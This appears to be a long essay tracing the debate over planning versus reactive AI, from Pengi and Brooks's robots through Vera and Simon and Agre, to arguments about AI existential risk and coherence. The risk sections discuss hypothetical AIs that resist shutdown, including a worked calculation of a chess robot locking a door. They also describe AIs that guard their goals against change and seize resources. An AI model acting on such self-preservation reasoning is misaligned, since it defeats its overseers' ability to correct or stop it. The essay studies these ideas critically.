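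They claim that difficult thinking takes place against a background of arrangements that keep most decisions separate, not that people could live entirely by reacting. This fits both sides of the earlier dispute fairly well. Ginsberg was right that a controller cannot store the answer to every possible problem without becoming impractically large, and Chapman was right that many tasks are much simpler than the number of situations suggests. A controller without planning can be small where the surroundings keep decisions apart and allow mistakes to be corrected. It may have to be large when a new goal connects decisions that used to be separate, or when no later action can undo an early mistake.

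This difficulty could arise even in Toast's kitchen. In the sample run, the omelette took three eggs and the pancake batter took one. With only three eggs left and orders for both dishes, a cook who breaks one into the pancake batter can no longer make the omelette. Somebody could add a rule about counting eggs first, but only after thinking of the problem, and a different shortage would need a different rule.

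## Whether goal-free systems only hide their goals (1991–1997)

Ginsberg had objected that controllers without planning would be too large. In 1993 Vera and Simon claimed instead that Pengi and Brooks's robots already contained the symbols and representations that their builders rejected, and that no action can be purposeful without some internal representation of a goal. If so, "situated action" was a new name for a familiar kind of program. The journal *Cognitive Science* published their article together with replies from several of the people it criticized.

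### A curve in the road

Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something. A physical symbol system must be able to compare two such patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match. It also has a memory for storing patterns and combining them into larger structures, and it has processes that turn sensory input into symbols and symbols into movements. For example, a person who sees a cat may form a symbol that stands for the cat. The symbol doesn't have to be a word, and the person doesn't have to be conscious of it.

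Much of their argument depends on that last point. An experienced driver follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel, and the critics had used such examples to argue that skilled people deal with their surroundings directly. Vera and Simon reply that there is no "curving road" on the driver's retina. The visual system has to produce that description from a complex image, and the motor system has to turn the decision to steer left into muscle movements. Between these two steps, a single rule is enough: if the road curves left, turn left. In their view, driving feels direct because unconscious processing has made the rule simple.

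Vera and Simon treat Pengi the same way. Agre and Chapman had said that *the-bee-I-am-attacking* was unlike a traditional symbol, since it may pick out different bees at different moments. Vera and Simon answer that "this" and "she" also change what they refer to, and nobody denies that these words are symbols. They add that Pengi's markers must belong to its internal representation, because Pengi has no way to put a mark on a bee itself. They call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because the robots turn sonar readings into numbers and the numbers into motor commands. The article concludes that psychology needs no new language or research agenda to study situated action.

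The point about "this" and "she" is convincing, but the definition becomes very broad as the article goes on. Vera and Simon see "every reason" to regard even the nerve impulses in an inborn reflex as symbols, because the impulses stand for whatever caused them. They also count the information in DNA. In a footnote, they say they believe a neural network trained to steer a vehicle is symbolic too, but they decline to discuss it. The metal strip in a crude thermostat might still fall outside the definition because it has no memory, but its bend stands for cold about as well as a nerve impulse stands for its cause. If almost any controller qualifies, knowing that Pengi uses symbols doesn't help much in predicting what it will do.

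### Two ways to move a tower

The best part of the article is a comparison of two programs that plainly do use symbols. Both solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

One program works by goal recursion. To move three disks to C, it must first move the top two to B, which is a smaller puzzle of the same kind. It adds this goal to a stored list of unfinished goals and breaks it down until it reaches a move it can make. It can solve the puzzle by working from this list, without looking at the pegs.

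The other program is perceptual and stores no such list. It looks for the largest disk that is not yet on C and moves it there if it can. If it can't, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg, repeating this step until it finds a disk it can move. After every move it looks at the pegs again.

Without interference, both programs solve the three-disk puzzle in the same seven moves. After the third move, the largest disk is alone on A and the other two are on B. If someone then moves the smallest disk to C, the recursive program still outputs its next move, the largest disk to C, which is now illegal. The perceptual program detects that the smallest disk is in the way, moves it back to B and continues.

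Vera and Simon use the comparison to show that a symbolic program can act just as the critics recommended, and it supports that claim well. It also shows that the disagreement over symbols is irrelevant to whether a program recovers when somebody interferes. Both programs are symbolic but only one recovers, and the difference comes from the stored list.

The perceptual program has an explicit goal but no plan, by the test used for STRIPS, in which replacing a piece of data redirects the behavior. The program stores the identity of the target peg, and it still works if someone chooses a different peg.

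People use both methods. According to Vera and Simon, beginners often work perceptually and tend to move toward recursion as they become more skilled, which counts against the view that practice always replaces planning with direct response. Many people also learn the sequence of disks to move (1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4), which works well until they are interrupted. An experimenter could therefore learn something about a person's method by moving a disk while the person is looking away.

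The article describes work by the psychologist Jill Larkin, who recorded 100 errors that people made while brewing coffee. In 70 of them, the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. Such errors would be expected if people rely on what they can see and keep little in memory.

Vera and Simon deal less satisfactorily with Suchman's canoeist. They object that anyone likely to be forced off the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids, though they grant that even experts sometimes have to abandon theirs. They add that most plans are really "strategies", which determine each action from current information. If any such strategy is a plan, then Pengi's circuit is also a plan, and the disagreement disappears by definition. But they also make the testable claim that after dodging a rock, an expert heads back toward the path she chose beforehand. A canoeist who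 had dropped her plan would instead take the easiest way down from where she was. Filming a few canoeists could help settle this, but Vera and Simon appeal to the intuitions of experienced canoeists and the sayings of stunt men.

### Replies about the word "symbol"

Vera and Simon treated situated action as a special case of symbol processing. In their reply, James Greeno and Joyce Moore, who studied learning, preferred to treat the use of symbols as a special case of situated activity, and to reserve the word "symbol" for things that somebody interprets as representing something. This is largely a choice of vocabulary, since a driver would take the bend in the same way under either description, but it may affect which experiments a psychologist thinks of running.

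In *Response to Vera and Simon*, Clancey made a claim with more empirical content. He denied that structures in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people create and use in everyday life. He was willing to call both neural maps and smoke signals symbols, but he wanted a science of symbols to distinguish how each kind is built and develops. He argued that representations in the brain, unlike the descriptions a person writes and stores in a program, are neither fixed forms nor encoded in a language. Evidence about human memory could support or undermine this claim, but it would not change anyone's predictions about Pengi, whose workings nobody disputed.

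Suchman also replied, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Vera and Simon had taken her to deny any causal relation between plans and actions, but her 2007 book treats that relation as an open question, so the disagreement is smaller than their reading suggests.

### Brooks and the weather rock

The philosopher Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, agrees with Vera and Simon that representation does not distinguish Brooks's robots from older AI. But they think both kinds of machine represent the world, while he argues that neither does, at least in any sense that makes a difference to the machine.

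Müller's example is a rock hanging from a tree outside a club in Australia. A sign explains that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. People can learn about the weather from the rock, but it represents the weather only for them. Müller thinks much the same is true of a number in a computer's memory. A programmer may read it as a location in a room, but the program runs identically however anyone reads it. Brooks's robots merely lack data that look like representations to people.

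On this reading, Brooks's target was central control, in which one component collects everything the machine knows and decides for the rest. This helps explain why he allowed partial models and maps while insisting that his robots had "no central locus of control". It also points to differences that engineers can observe. Müller cites a standard AI textbook's claim that robots of Brooks's type have trouble combining sensor data over time and that their tasks are hard to change.

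Müller is right that the programmer's interpretation of a number doesn't affect the machine, but the number itself can greatly affect what the machine does. When Allen is driving toward a distant point, changing the stored angle sends it somewhere else. Allen therefore has a replaceable target, even if we leave open the hard philosophical question of whether the angle means anything *to* Allen.

### Tasks that reach beyond the senses

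David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, raised an objection that does concern behavior. His paper *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) appeared alongside one of Brooks's in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Kirsh accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its senses are tuned to the right features of its surroundings. But he thought some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts or become much easier with them. His examples included preparing for events the creature cannot yet sense, predicting what others will do, and following advice. He argued that adding more insect-like layers would not produce these abilities.

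Vera and Simon give an example that fits his argument. If someone carries a chimpanzee through a familiar area to hidden food, the chimpanzee will later take the most direct route to the food, whatever path the person took. It may sense nothing at the start that points toward the food, so it must have stored something about where the food is and be able to use it in a new way.

Brooks could have answered that Toto, a robot without a central planner, stored a map in its active modules and could travel to landmarks it couldn't sense. This would be only a partial answer, because Toto's map linked neighboring landmarks, which gave it no obvious way to work out a shortcut across unfamiliar ground. A robot with enough stored structure to take the shortcut would no longer be a good example of control without a world model.

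Vera and Simon also describe two larger systems. One, Phoenix, fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers had reflexes that pulled them away from approaching flames within seconds, while a planner worked over hours on problems such as getting two bulldozers to the same side of a fire. Its designers did not believe that reflexes alone could bring the bulldozers together. They may well have been right, but Vera and Simon mention no trial without the planner.

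Navlab, a robot vehicle, provides better evidence because its engineers could see what its reactive part lacked. In one version, a neural network learned to steer by matching camera images of the road to a human driver's steering. It followed roads very well, but it could not choose a left turn to reach a destination on the left. After turning from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road, it also did not switch to the network trained for the wider road. A separate component with a map made these decisions. The network lacked a destination and enough knowledge of the route to act on one.

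The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought Brooks was wrong to insist on robots. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he proposed studying "softbots", programs that act inside real software such as an operating system. A softbot must handle incomplete information and changes made by other users, but it costs far less to build and test than a robot. Müller cites Etzioni's proposal when he argues that having a body is not what sets Brooks's approach apart.

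Software, however, removes one of the difficulties that Brooks and Agre cared about most. Every file has a name, and a command returns an exact answer, so a softbot's symbols are already connected to the things they refer to. In the terms Agre and Chapman used about plans, everything in this world has a bar code. Etzioni regarded this as an advantage because it let researchers work on reasoning. He was right if the aim is to build agents that work with files and databases, but we learn much less from a softbot about how an agent finds its way around a kitchen.

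### Words with two senses

Donald Norman, who introduced the 1993 journal issue, expected defenders of an established method to discount the powers, or even the novelty, of a new one (quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*). Agre replied in that issue with *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993) and explained the pattern more fully in his 1997 essay.

He argues that AI's technical words have both a formal sense and an everyday one. In a research paper, "planning" has to mean something exact about data structures and procedures, or nobody could build the program. But the program is impressive partly because of what the word means in ordinary life. A machine that plans a shopping trip sounds like more of an achievement than one that rearranges lists. The everyday sense also helps researchers carry a technique from one subject to another, for example from storytelling to engineering design.

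When researchers study people, they drop the exact definition of planning and can describe any structure or purpose in anybody's behavior as the result of planning. According to Agre, this "is simply how the word is used" rather than a hypothesis about behavior. He traces the habit to the very broad definition of a Plan in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. In practice the book used the word for much more specific things, sometimes a simple feedback loop and sometimes a branching tree of steps. Most later researchers adopted the tree sense. When a critic denied that people have such trees in their heads, colleagues thought the critic was denying that any coherent process orders people's behavior, which they found "just short of unintelligible".

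Agre includes himself in the diagnosis and does not accuse anyone of deception. As a student he looked for an original approach to how machines might learn concepts, but every attempt led him back to the same mathematical structure, which others had already explored. When he turned to philosophy for help, he could at first read it only as a description of some mechanism, and read that way it made no sense.

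He identifies four obstacles to building an alternative:

1. Researchers have difficulty noticing all the assumptions in their current practice, which run from technical methods to the conventions of a research paper.
2. A new intuition about how people act does not readily turn into a new way of building something.
3. Colleagues can describe any new method in the existing vocabulary and conclude that it is nothing new.
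4. A worthwhile program needs several methods working together. The researcher usually has to borrow the old ones for the remaining parts, and they pull the new method back toward the old mechanisms.

Agre thought Pengi had the first and fourth of these problems, since it still had an overhead view of its world, like the programs it was meant to replace.

### From revolution to engagement

Agre at first thought that AI rested on one mistaken metaphor, the mind as a place inside the head where thinking happens, and that he could rebuild the field by replacing this metaphor with interaction. By 1997 he thought this was impossible, and he proposed a critical technical practice instead.

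Agre asked critics to keep working with people whose assumptions they reject. When a project appears to rest on a mistaken idea of human action, the critic works out what trouble that mistake should cause in the program, then looks for signs of it. If the trouble is there, the critic uses it to revise the underlying idea rather than to declare that AI has failed, and someone builds the next program on the revised idea. That program will have problems of its own, ideally more instructive ones. Agre thought that such work required a "split identity", with one foot in design and the other in criticism.

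He was unsure how much he had achieved. Other researchers cited the Pengi paper extensively, but he thought this was partly because American military funders had begun to take an interest in autonomous battlefield robots.

Critical technical practice found most of its followers outside AI. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, reports that researchers in human–computer interaction have adopted it widely. Blackwell, who was an AI engineer when Agre was at MIT, doubts that many people can be both maker and critic. He also restates Agre's worry about vocabulary, noting that the names in a program's source code don't affect how the compiled program runs, so a researcher can call a procedure "thinking" or "reasoning" regardless of what it does.

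Blackwell sees a similar danger in language models, which he calls purely imitative at a technical level, although their text makes them seem to offer reasoned descriptions. His caution about labels is sensible, but it also applies to "purely imitative". Developers also train many current models by rewarding successful results, and whether this gives a model anything like a goal depends on the model itself, whichever label is used.

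Masís (2014) presents a different criticism in *Making AI Philosophical Again*. Agre had drawn on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, for whom a hammer in use is less an object than a possibility for action. Masís reports an objection by Hubert Dreyfus, the philosophical critic of AI, that Agre's deictic representations turned such possibilities back into objects because Agre defined each one in advance and hard-wired when it was relevant. Masís concludes that no program can fully capture the open character of human existence. Dreyfus's objection is accurate for Pengi, since its programmers decided beforehand what would be relevant. The general conclusion is much harder to assess, because Masís does not say what task a program would fail at if he were right.

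### Testing Agre's diagnosis

Vera and Simon's article is good evidence for Agre's point about vocabulary. They stretch "plan" to include any strategy that responds to the current situation and "symbol" to include a nerve impulse, then declare that situated action is not a new approach to cognition.

Yet the same article is evidence against Agre's claim that the vocabulary makes alternatives so hard to conceive. Vera and Simon describe the perceptual program for the tower in their own terms, and say exactly when it would succeed where the recursive one fails. Builders of three-layer robots also adopted reactive controllers but kept the word "planning". Agre also disliked being told to prove his ideas by writing better programs. But when Ginsberg claimed that certain tasks needed enormous controllers, Chapman answered with a program of 152 gates, which clarified the dispute more than an argument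 about definitions could have.

Agre's method also never allows for the possibility that the assumption under criticism is correct. If the critic predicts trouble in a program and finds none, Agre suggests asking why people have overlooked it, and lists several places where it might be hidden. Trouble can be hard to see, as he says, but always assuming it is there makes the method as hard to refute as the loose sense of "planning".

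The way out is to ask narrower questions, whose answers depend on what a system does when somebody interferes with it:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does it follow a stored series of steps? | Change its surroundings midway, and see whether it goes on to a step that no longer makes sense |
| Does it consult a stored goal? | Replace the stored item, and see whether its behavior turns toward another outcome |
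| Does it remember things it cannot sense? | Hide something it has already encountered, and see whether its behavior still takes this into account |
| Does one component control the rest? | Disable the components one at a time, and see which behaviors survive |

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. The perceptual program for the tower, for example, stores a goal but no series of steps. If a plan is any process that gives order to behavior, no comparable test could show that a system lacks one. The planning model is then true of everything that acts in an orderly way, including Pengi, and predicts nothing in particular. If a plan is a stored series of steps, the model is true of Shakey and false of Pengi.

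The word "goal" can be applied just as loosely. An observer can find an outcome that fits almost any behavior, just as a mathematician can construct a utility function for any behavior to maximize. Defenders of the planning model are wrong to infer from orderly behavior that a system must contain a description of what it is trying to achieve. Critics are also wrong if they find no such description inside the system and conclude that it isn't directed at anything. Pengi reliably goes after bees, and its goal is hidden only in the sense that its designers spread it through the wiring instead of storing it as a single item that someone could find and replace.

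## What the robots do and do not show about AI risk (2008–2026)

The best-known argument for catastrophic AI risk is about systems that pursue goals. Machines like Pengi store no description of their goals, so it matters whether they are exceptions to the argument and whether more capable machines could be too.

### Where the argument gets its goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented an early version of the argument at a conference in March 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) claims, for example, that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its designers are very careful.

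An example with invented numbers shows how this could follow from chess alone. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running. Someone is coming to switch it off, and if it does nothing, it expects no more wins. It could try to lock the door, which would take as long as winning ten games and has a 50% chance of working, so it would expect 0.5 × 990 = 495 wins. A robot that maximizes expected utility would therefore try to lock the door, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

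The same reasoning applies to computing power, which would help the robot win more games, and to the goal itself, since a robot that let someone change its goal to checkers would win less at chess. Omohundro mentions some exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a desire for revenge, despite the harm to its other goals, if rivals could see that it had done so and would then leave it alone. *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper the talk was based on, calls these tendencies "drives" and says that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

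Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims help with nearly all final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats, and it might treat people as both resources and threats.

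A maximizing agent may keep using resources even when its goal is modest. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking had no downside and no other action had a higher expected utility. STRIPS would have stopped as soon as it had proved the goal. The example suggests that much of the danger comes from maximizing, which is a stronger assumption than having a goal.

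Neither of Bostrom's theses states that an advanced AI will have a final goal. His case for self-preservation assumes an agent whose goal extends into the future. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He says he does not care whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He also gives a coherence argument for expecting such systems to become maximizers.

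The gap also appears in a paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, which reconstructs the argument that AI is an existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about the paper, gives the conclusion that such an AI "might have a goal" at odds with human existence. Concluding that it probably will have one requires a further premise, that advanced AI will choose its actions for their effect on some lasting objective.

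Omohundro's chess robot has to score possible futures, foresee that being switched off would lower the score, and act on the comparison. Allen does none of this. It would not have resisted someone unplugging the separate computer that did most of its processing, even though, with only its bottom layer running, it would roll away from a person reaching for its off switch, which might look like self-protection.

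### Four claims about machines without a stored goal

Someone who cites these robots against the risk argument could mean any of four things:

1. A system can be competent without an explicit goal.
2. Such a system has no as-if goal either.
3. It remains without goals as its competence broadens.
4. Developers will build advanced AI in this way.

The robots are good evidence that a machine can be competent without an explicit goal, at least in narrow tasks. Genghis walked over rough ground and Pengi won some of its games. Brooks gives a commercial example in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). When the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company iRobot, detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it stops exploring and circles the spot until the noise falls below a set level. It stores that level, as a digital thermostat stores a temperature, but it has no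 description of a clean floor and no concept of a house.

A Roomba does have an as-if goal, since its owner can predict what it will do by assuming that it is trying to clean the floor. Brooks himself calls it perhaps the robot with the most "volition and intention" in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn of human extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), need only this observable sense of wanting. For them, a system wants the outcomes it steers toward. A chess program that protects its queen and presses its attack wants to win in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. Finding no stored goal inside a machine would therefore not count against their argument.

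Systems that act as if they have goals differ greatly in how many obstacles they can get around. A Roomba copes with rearranged furniture but can do nothing about an owner who cancels its schedule. A strong chess program can overcome almost any defense on the board but can't stop someone from unplugging it. The risk argument depends on a system that can get around people who are trying to stop or change it. None of the robots of the 1980s came close to that, but this may be because they could sense and do so little, rather than because they lacked a stored goal.

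The robots' history gives little support to the idea that machines stay free of goals as they become more broadly competent. When engineers wanted a robot to do more than one job, they gave it a component that accepted replaceable goals. Jonsson and Bäckström's proof also means that, for some kinds of problem, no controller that is both small and fast can always succeed. But a robot that carries out one request after another has many explicit goals and perhaps no objective that lasts through all of them, so this history does not directly support predictions of a single-minded maximizer either.

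Omohundro has a different reason to expect explicit goals. He accepts that designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. But if the system can reason about the future, he argues, it will realize that later versions of itself will make further changes, and it will want those changes to serve its present goals. It therefore has reason to work out its goals and write them down. This argument applies only to a system that already judges its future by its present goals. Pengi's circuits compare positions on a board and could not evaluate a proposal to rewire them. The robots cannot show whether broad competence brings that ability, since none of them was broadly competent.

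What developers will build depends partly on economics. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence have typically assumed a mind like that of a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing range of services, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, agents are one class of product and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in Pablo, 2022, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum).

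Drexler's services and Brooks's layers both divide intelligence among specialized parts. But Drexler's model concerns how AI is developed and organized, and a single service could contain a planner with an explicit goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he says the abstract model fits the era of language models quite well, even though the technology has diverged far from what he anticipated.

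He is right that a translation service needs no ambitions, but companies also sell AI agents for long tasks. Someone has to decide what to do with a collection of services, so a customer who wants money might prefer an agent that can be left alone to earn it. Keep The Future Human, a proposal to redirect the industry toward "tool AI", argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. The proposal includes caps on computing power, which suggests that its supporters do not expect the market to stop at tools by itself.

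### What survives as a possibility and what fails as a forecast

Orthogonality is a claim about what could exist, so refuting it would require showing that machines above a certain level of intelligence cannot have certain final goals. Pengi plays Pengo without a stored goal, but that does not show that an equally good player couldn't have one.

Bostrom writes that the orthogonality thesis could be true even of a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, provided that someone could build it to pursue any given final goal. He also notes that a combination of goal and intelligence may be possible but not easy to build. His article does not discuss Brooks, Suchman, Agre or Chapman, but their work gives him no reason to withdraw the thesis.

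*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a "switcheroo" to treat the possibility of a hostile AI as a forecast. Bostrom's arguments are reasonable grounds for rejecting the idea that an AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but the post argues that they don't show a hostile AI is likely.

The robots matter more to the forecast that advanced AI will be a maximizer, because they show that engineers can produce at least some kinds of competence without specifying an objective anywhere in the machine. Someone who makes this forecast therefore has to explain why the methods that lead to advanced AI will produce a maximizer. The robots don't make this hard to explain, because methods that work for walking or collecting cans may be useless for running a company.

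Bostrom writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, would be not only possible but easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible for a machine like STRIPS, since a short goal formula is easier to write than a long one. It is less obvious for a machine that does not use a goal formula.

### Ends that come with the skills

Bostrom describes intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, with each possible agent as a point that could lie almost anywhere. An engineer can give STRIPS a new goal by typing a new formula, without changing its skill at planning. Pengi's goal cannot be changed separately in this way, because rewiring it for another goal would also remove much of what made it good at the game.

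Bostrom partly anticipates the problem. He says that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, and he treats this as one of several weak constraints on the orthogonality thesis. In Pengi, that integration was nearly all the work. A new goal would not have been much easier to add because its description was short. "Put the cubes in a neat row" is about as short as "kill the bees", but Pengi's existing circuits were useful only for killing bees.

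If advanced AI turned out to be like Pengi in this way, its goals would develop together with its abilities. Nobody could then accidentally create a superintelligence whose goal was to calculate pi by entering the wrong objective into a machine that was already competent.

A defender of orthogonality can reply that builders could still make machines with many different goals. Chapman used similar machinery for Pengi and for Blockhead, his block-stacking program, and with enough work he could presumably have built a version of Pengi whose penguin guarded bees. Training makes this easier, because developers can change the examples or rewards and retrain instead of wiring each response by hand. Orthogonality requires only that these different machines be possible, not that someone could remove the goal from a finished machine and leave its skills intact.

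This reply is enough to defend the thesis, but it doesn't establish how much work each goal would take or which goals a particular kind of training tends to produce. Estimating risk requires both answers, which have to come from studying trained systems.

Ends that are inseparable from a system's skills also carry risks. The Roomba responds to rattling because rattling usually means dirt. If a torn bag kept spilling rice in front of it, the robot would presumably keep circling there while the rest of the floor stayed dirty. Its engineers could fix this because they know which routine is responsible. But if a large trained network acquired a slightly wrong end along with its skills, its engineers might not know which part to change, and changing it might damage the skills.

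On the other hand, a goal built into the circuits would be harder to sabotage. Omohundro wants AI systems to safeguard their goals partly because a malicious arsonist might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. An arsonist could do that to a machine like STRIPS by editing one line, but he would have to rebuild the circuits of a machine like Pengi.

### Whether a clever machine would keep a foolish goal

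In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make a different objection to the argument. They accept both premises of their reconstruction but deny that the two can be combined, because "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. The paper does not cite Brooks, Suchman, Agre or Chapman, although Müller had written about Brooks's robots in 2007.

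Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Existing programs of this type are already superhuman, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, the improved program would have to consider more. It might realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine that could think of all this would never consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

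The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a paperclip maximizer can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But its only criterion for deciding is its final goal of maximizing paperclips, and by that standard, changing its goal is usually a bad idea.

Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximizer would accept because doing so would leave more paperclips. Häggström also concedes that objective moral facts, if they exist, would complicate his reply.

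Häggström has the stronger argument when the machine actually compares its options by a fixed criterion. Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general's final aim is still to win the war. Her wider view changes only her intermediate aims, as Häggström would expect.

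Häggström's reply is weaker when he does not specify how the machine works. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to maximize paperclips, but something like "maximize paperclips until you find a worthier goal". If every change of direction is taken as evidence that the original goal was more complicated, no behavior could show that a goal had changed. Vera and Simon similarly stretched the word "plan" to cover any strategy.

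A machine without a stored criterion cannot judge a proposed change to its goals, so Häggström's argument gives it no reason to resist one. People may be partly like this, if Suchman is right that they often recognize what they were aiming at only once they have found it. Häggström attributes human flexibility about goals largely to confusion over what our final goals are, though he admits it is debatable whether we have any final goals.

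Müller and Cannon come closest to addressing the question about goals near the end of their paper. They ask whether a superintelligent AI could lack motivation altogether, and whether such a system would still be an existential risk, but they do not try to answer either question.

### Danger without a maximizer

Brooks and Chapman both built machines that acted without a plan, but they have reached very different conclusions about AI risk. In his 2014 essay, Brooks wrote that deep learning does not give a machine "intent" or any overarching goals. He argued that a malevolent AI would need these, as well as dexterous hands and a deep understanding of people, and he expected this to take centuries.

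Three years later, Brooks (2017) rejected the paperclip scenario specifically. He argues that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. That may be true, but in the scenario a program could understand those problems and still have no reason to avoid causing them. Brooks does not explain why understanding the harm would lead the program to hold back.

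His argument about gradual change is better. He expects people to meet many less capable and merely annoying machines before any that could threaten them, and to adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way. Factories also take a long time to rewire, which slows the change. He adds that humans lived for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have their own desires, without proving theorems about them. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who demands mathematical proof of safety before building anything, but it is weaker for machines that may come to plan better than people, which horses never did.

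How much time people will have to adjust depends on how fast the machines improve, and Brooks's estimates of that pace have not held up well. In 2014 he wrote that no one was really trying to connect broad knowledge of the world, like that in IBM's question-answering system Watson, to a robot such as the Roomba. By 2025 several companies were connecting language models to robot controllers. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student could after a month of classes. Language models now write and repair much longer programs.

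He does not use his early robots as evidence in either essay. He does not mention them in the 2014 essay, and in the 2017 essay he mentions his years in artificial life and adaptive behavior only to say that those fields made some progress and then stalled.

Chapman, who wrote Pengi, is far more worried. In his online book *Better without AI* (2023), he says that AI might end the world but will more likely crush people's ability to make sense of it. He foresees governments taking radical actions that their leaders do not understand, and corporations unable to understand the strategies their AI systems give them. This harm would come from people acting on advice they cannot evaluate, so it does not require a machine with its own objective.

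Müller and Cannon also accept that AI could do catastrophic damage. They think the main problem is highly capable instrumental AI that someone designs or uses badly.

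## Whether competent agents are pushed toward maximizing (2018–2026)

Omohundro argues that capable agents will become maximizers because an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose things it values and gain nothing. A capable agent will therefore revise its choices until they fit one. If this coherence argument works, it should apply to robots with layered control systems as well as to planners.

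### A robot that pays to go in circles

Suppose a can-collecting robot like Herbert has three behaviors and an override rule for each pair:

- Recharging overrides exploring, so that the robot does not run flat far from its dock.
- Exploring overrides collecting, so that it does not spend all day at one desk.
- Collecting overrides recharging, because picking up a can within reach takes only seconds.

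Each rule is sensible by itself. A strict stack, in which higher layers always override lower ones, could not contain such a loop. But Hartley and Pipitone wanted lower behaviors to sometimes override higher ones, and a single exception can create a loop.

Let "prefers" mean only that the robot switches to a behavior when it gets the chance. Each switch costs one unit of energy, and a prankster controls which alternative is available by covering the dock or moving the cans. The robot starts with 30 units:

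| Current behavior | Available alternative | Robot's choice | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Exploring | Switch | 29 |
| Exploring | Recharging | Switch | 28 |
| Recharging | Collecting | Switch | 27 |

If the prankster acts fast enough, the robot ends up collecting again with three fewer units of charge, without having picked up a can or recharged. Ten rounds empty the battery. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to rank recharging above exploring, exploring above collecting, and collecting above recharging. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the same argument with someone who pays to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple.

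Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. An agent that makes these trades follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Here the robot could have refused every switch and kept its 30 units.

The link to maximizing comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

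- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

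The robot violates transitivity. A further premise of the coherence argument is that a sufficiently advanced agent will not follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such an agent's preferences will meet all four conditions.

### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that a superintelligent agent would look like a maximizer but denied that this told us much. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, starts from an agent's policy, the rule that determines its action *a* after any history *h* of events so far. He then defines a utility function:

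*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

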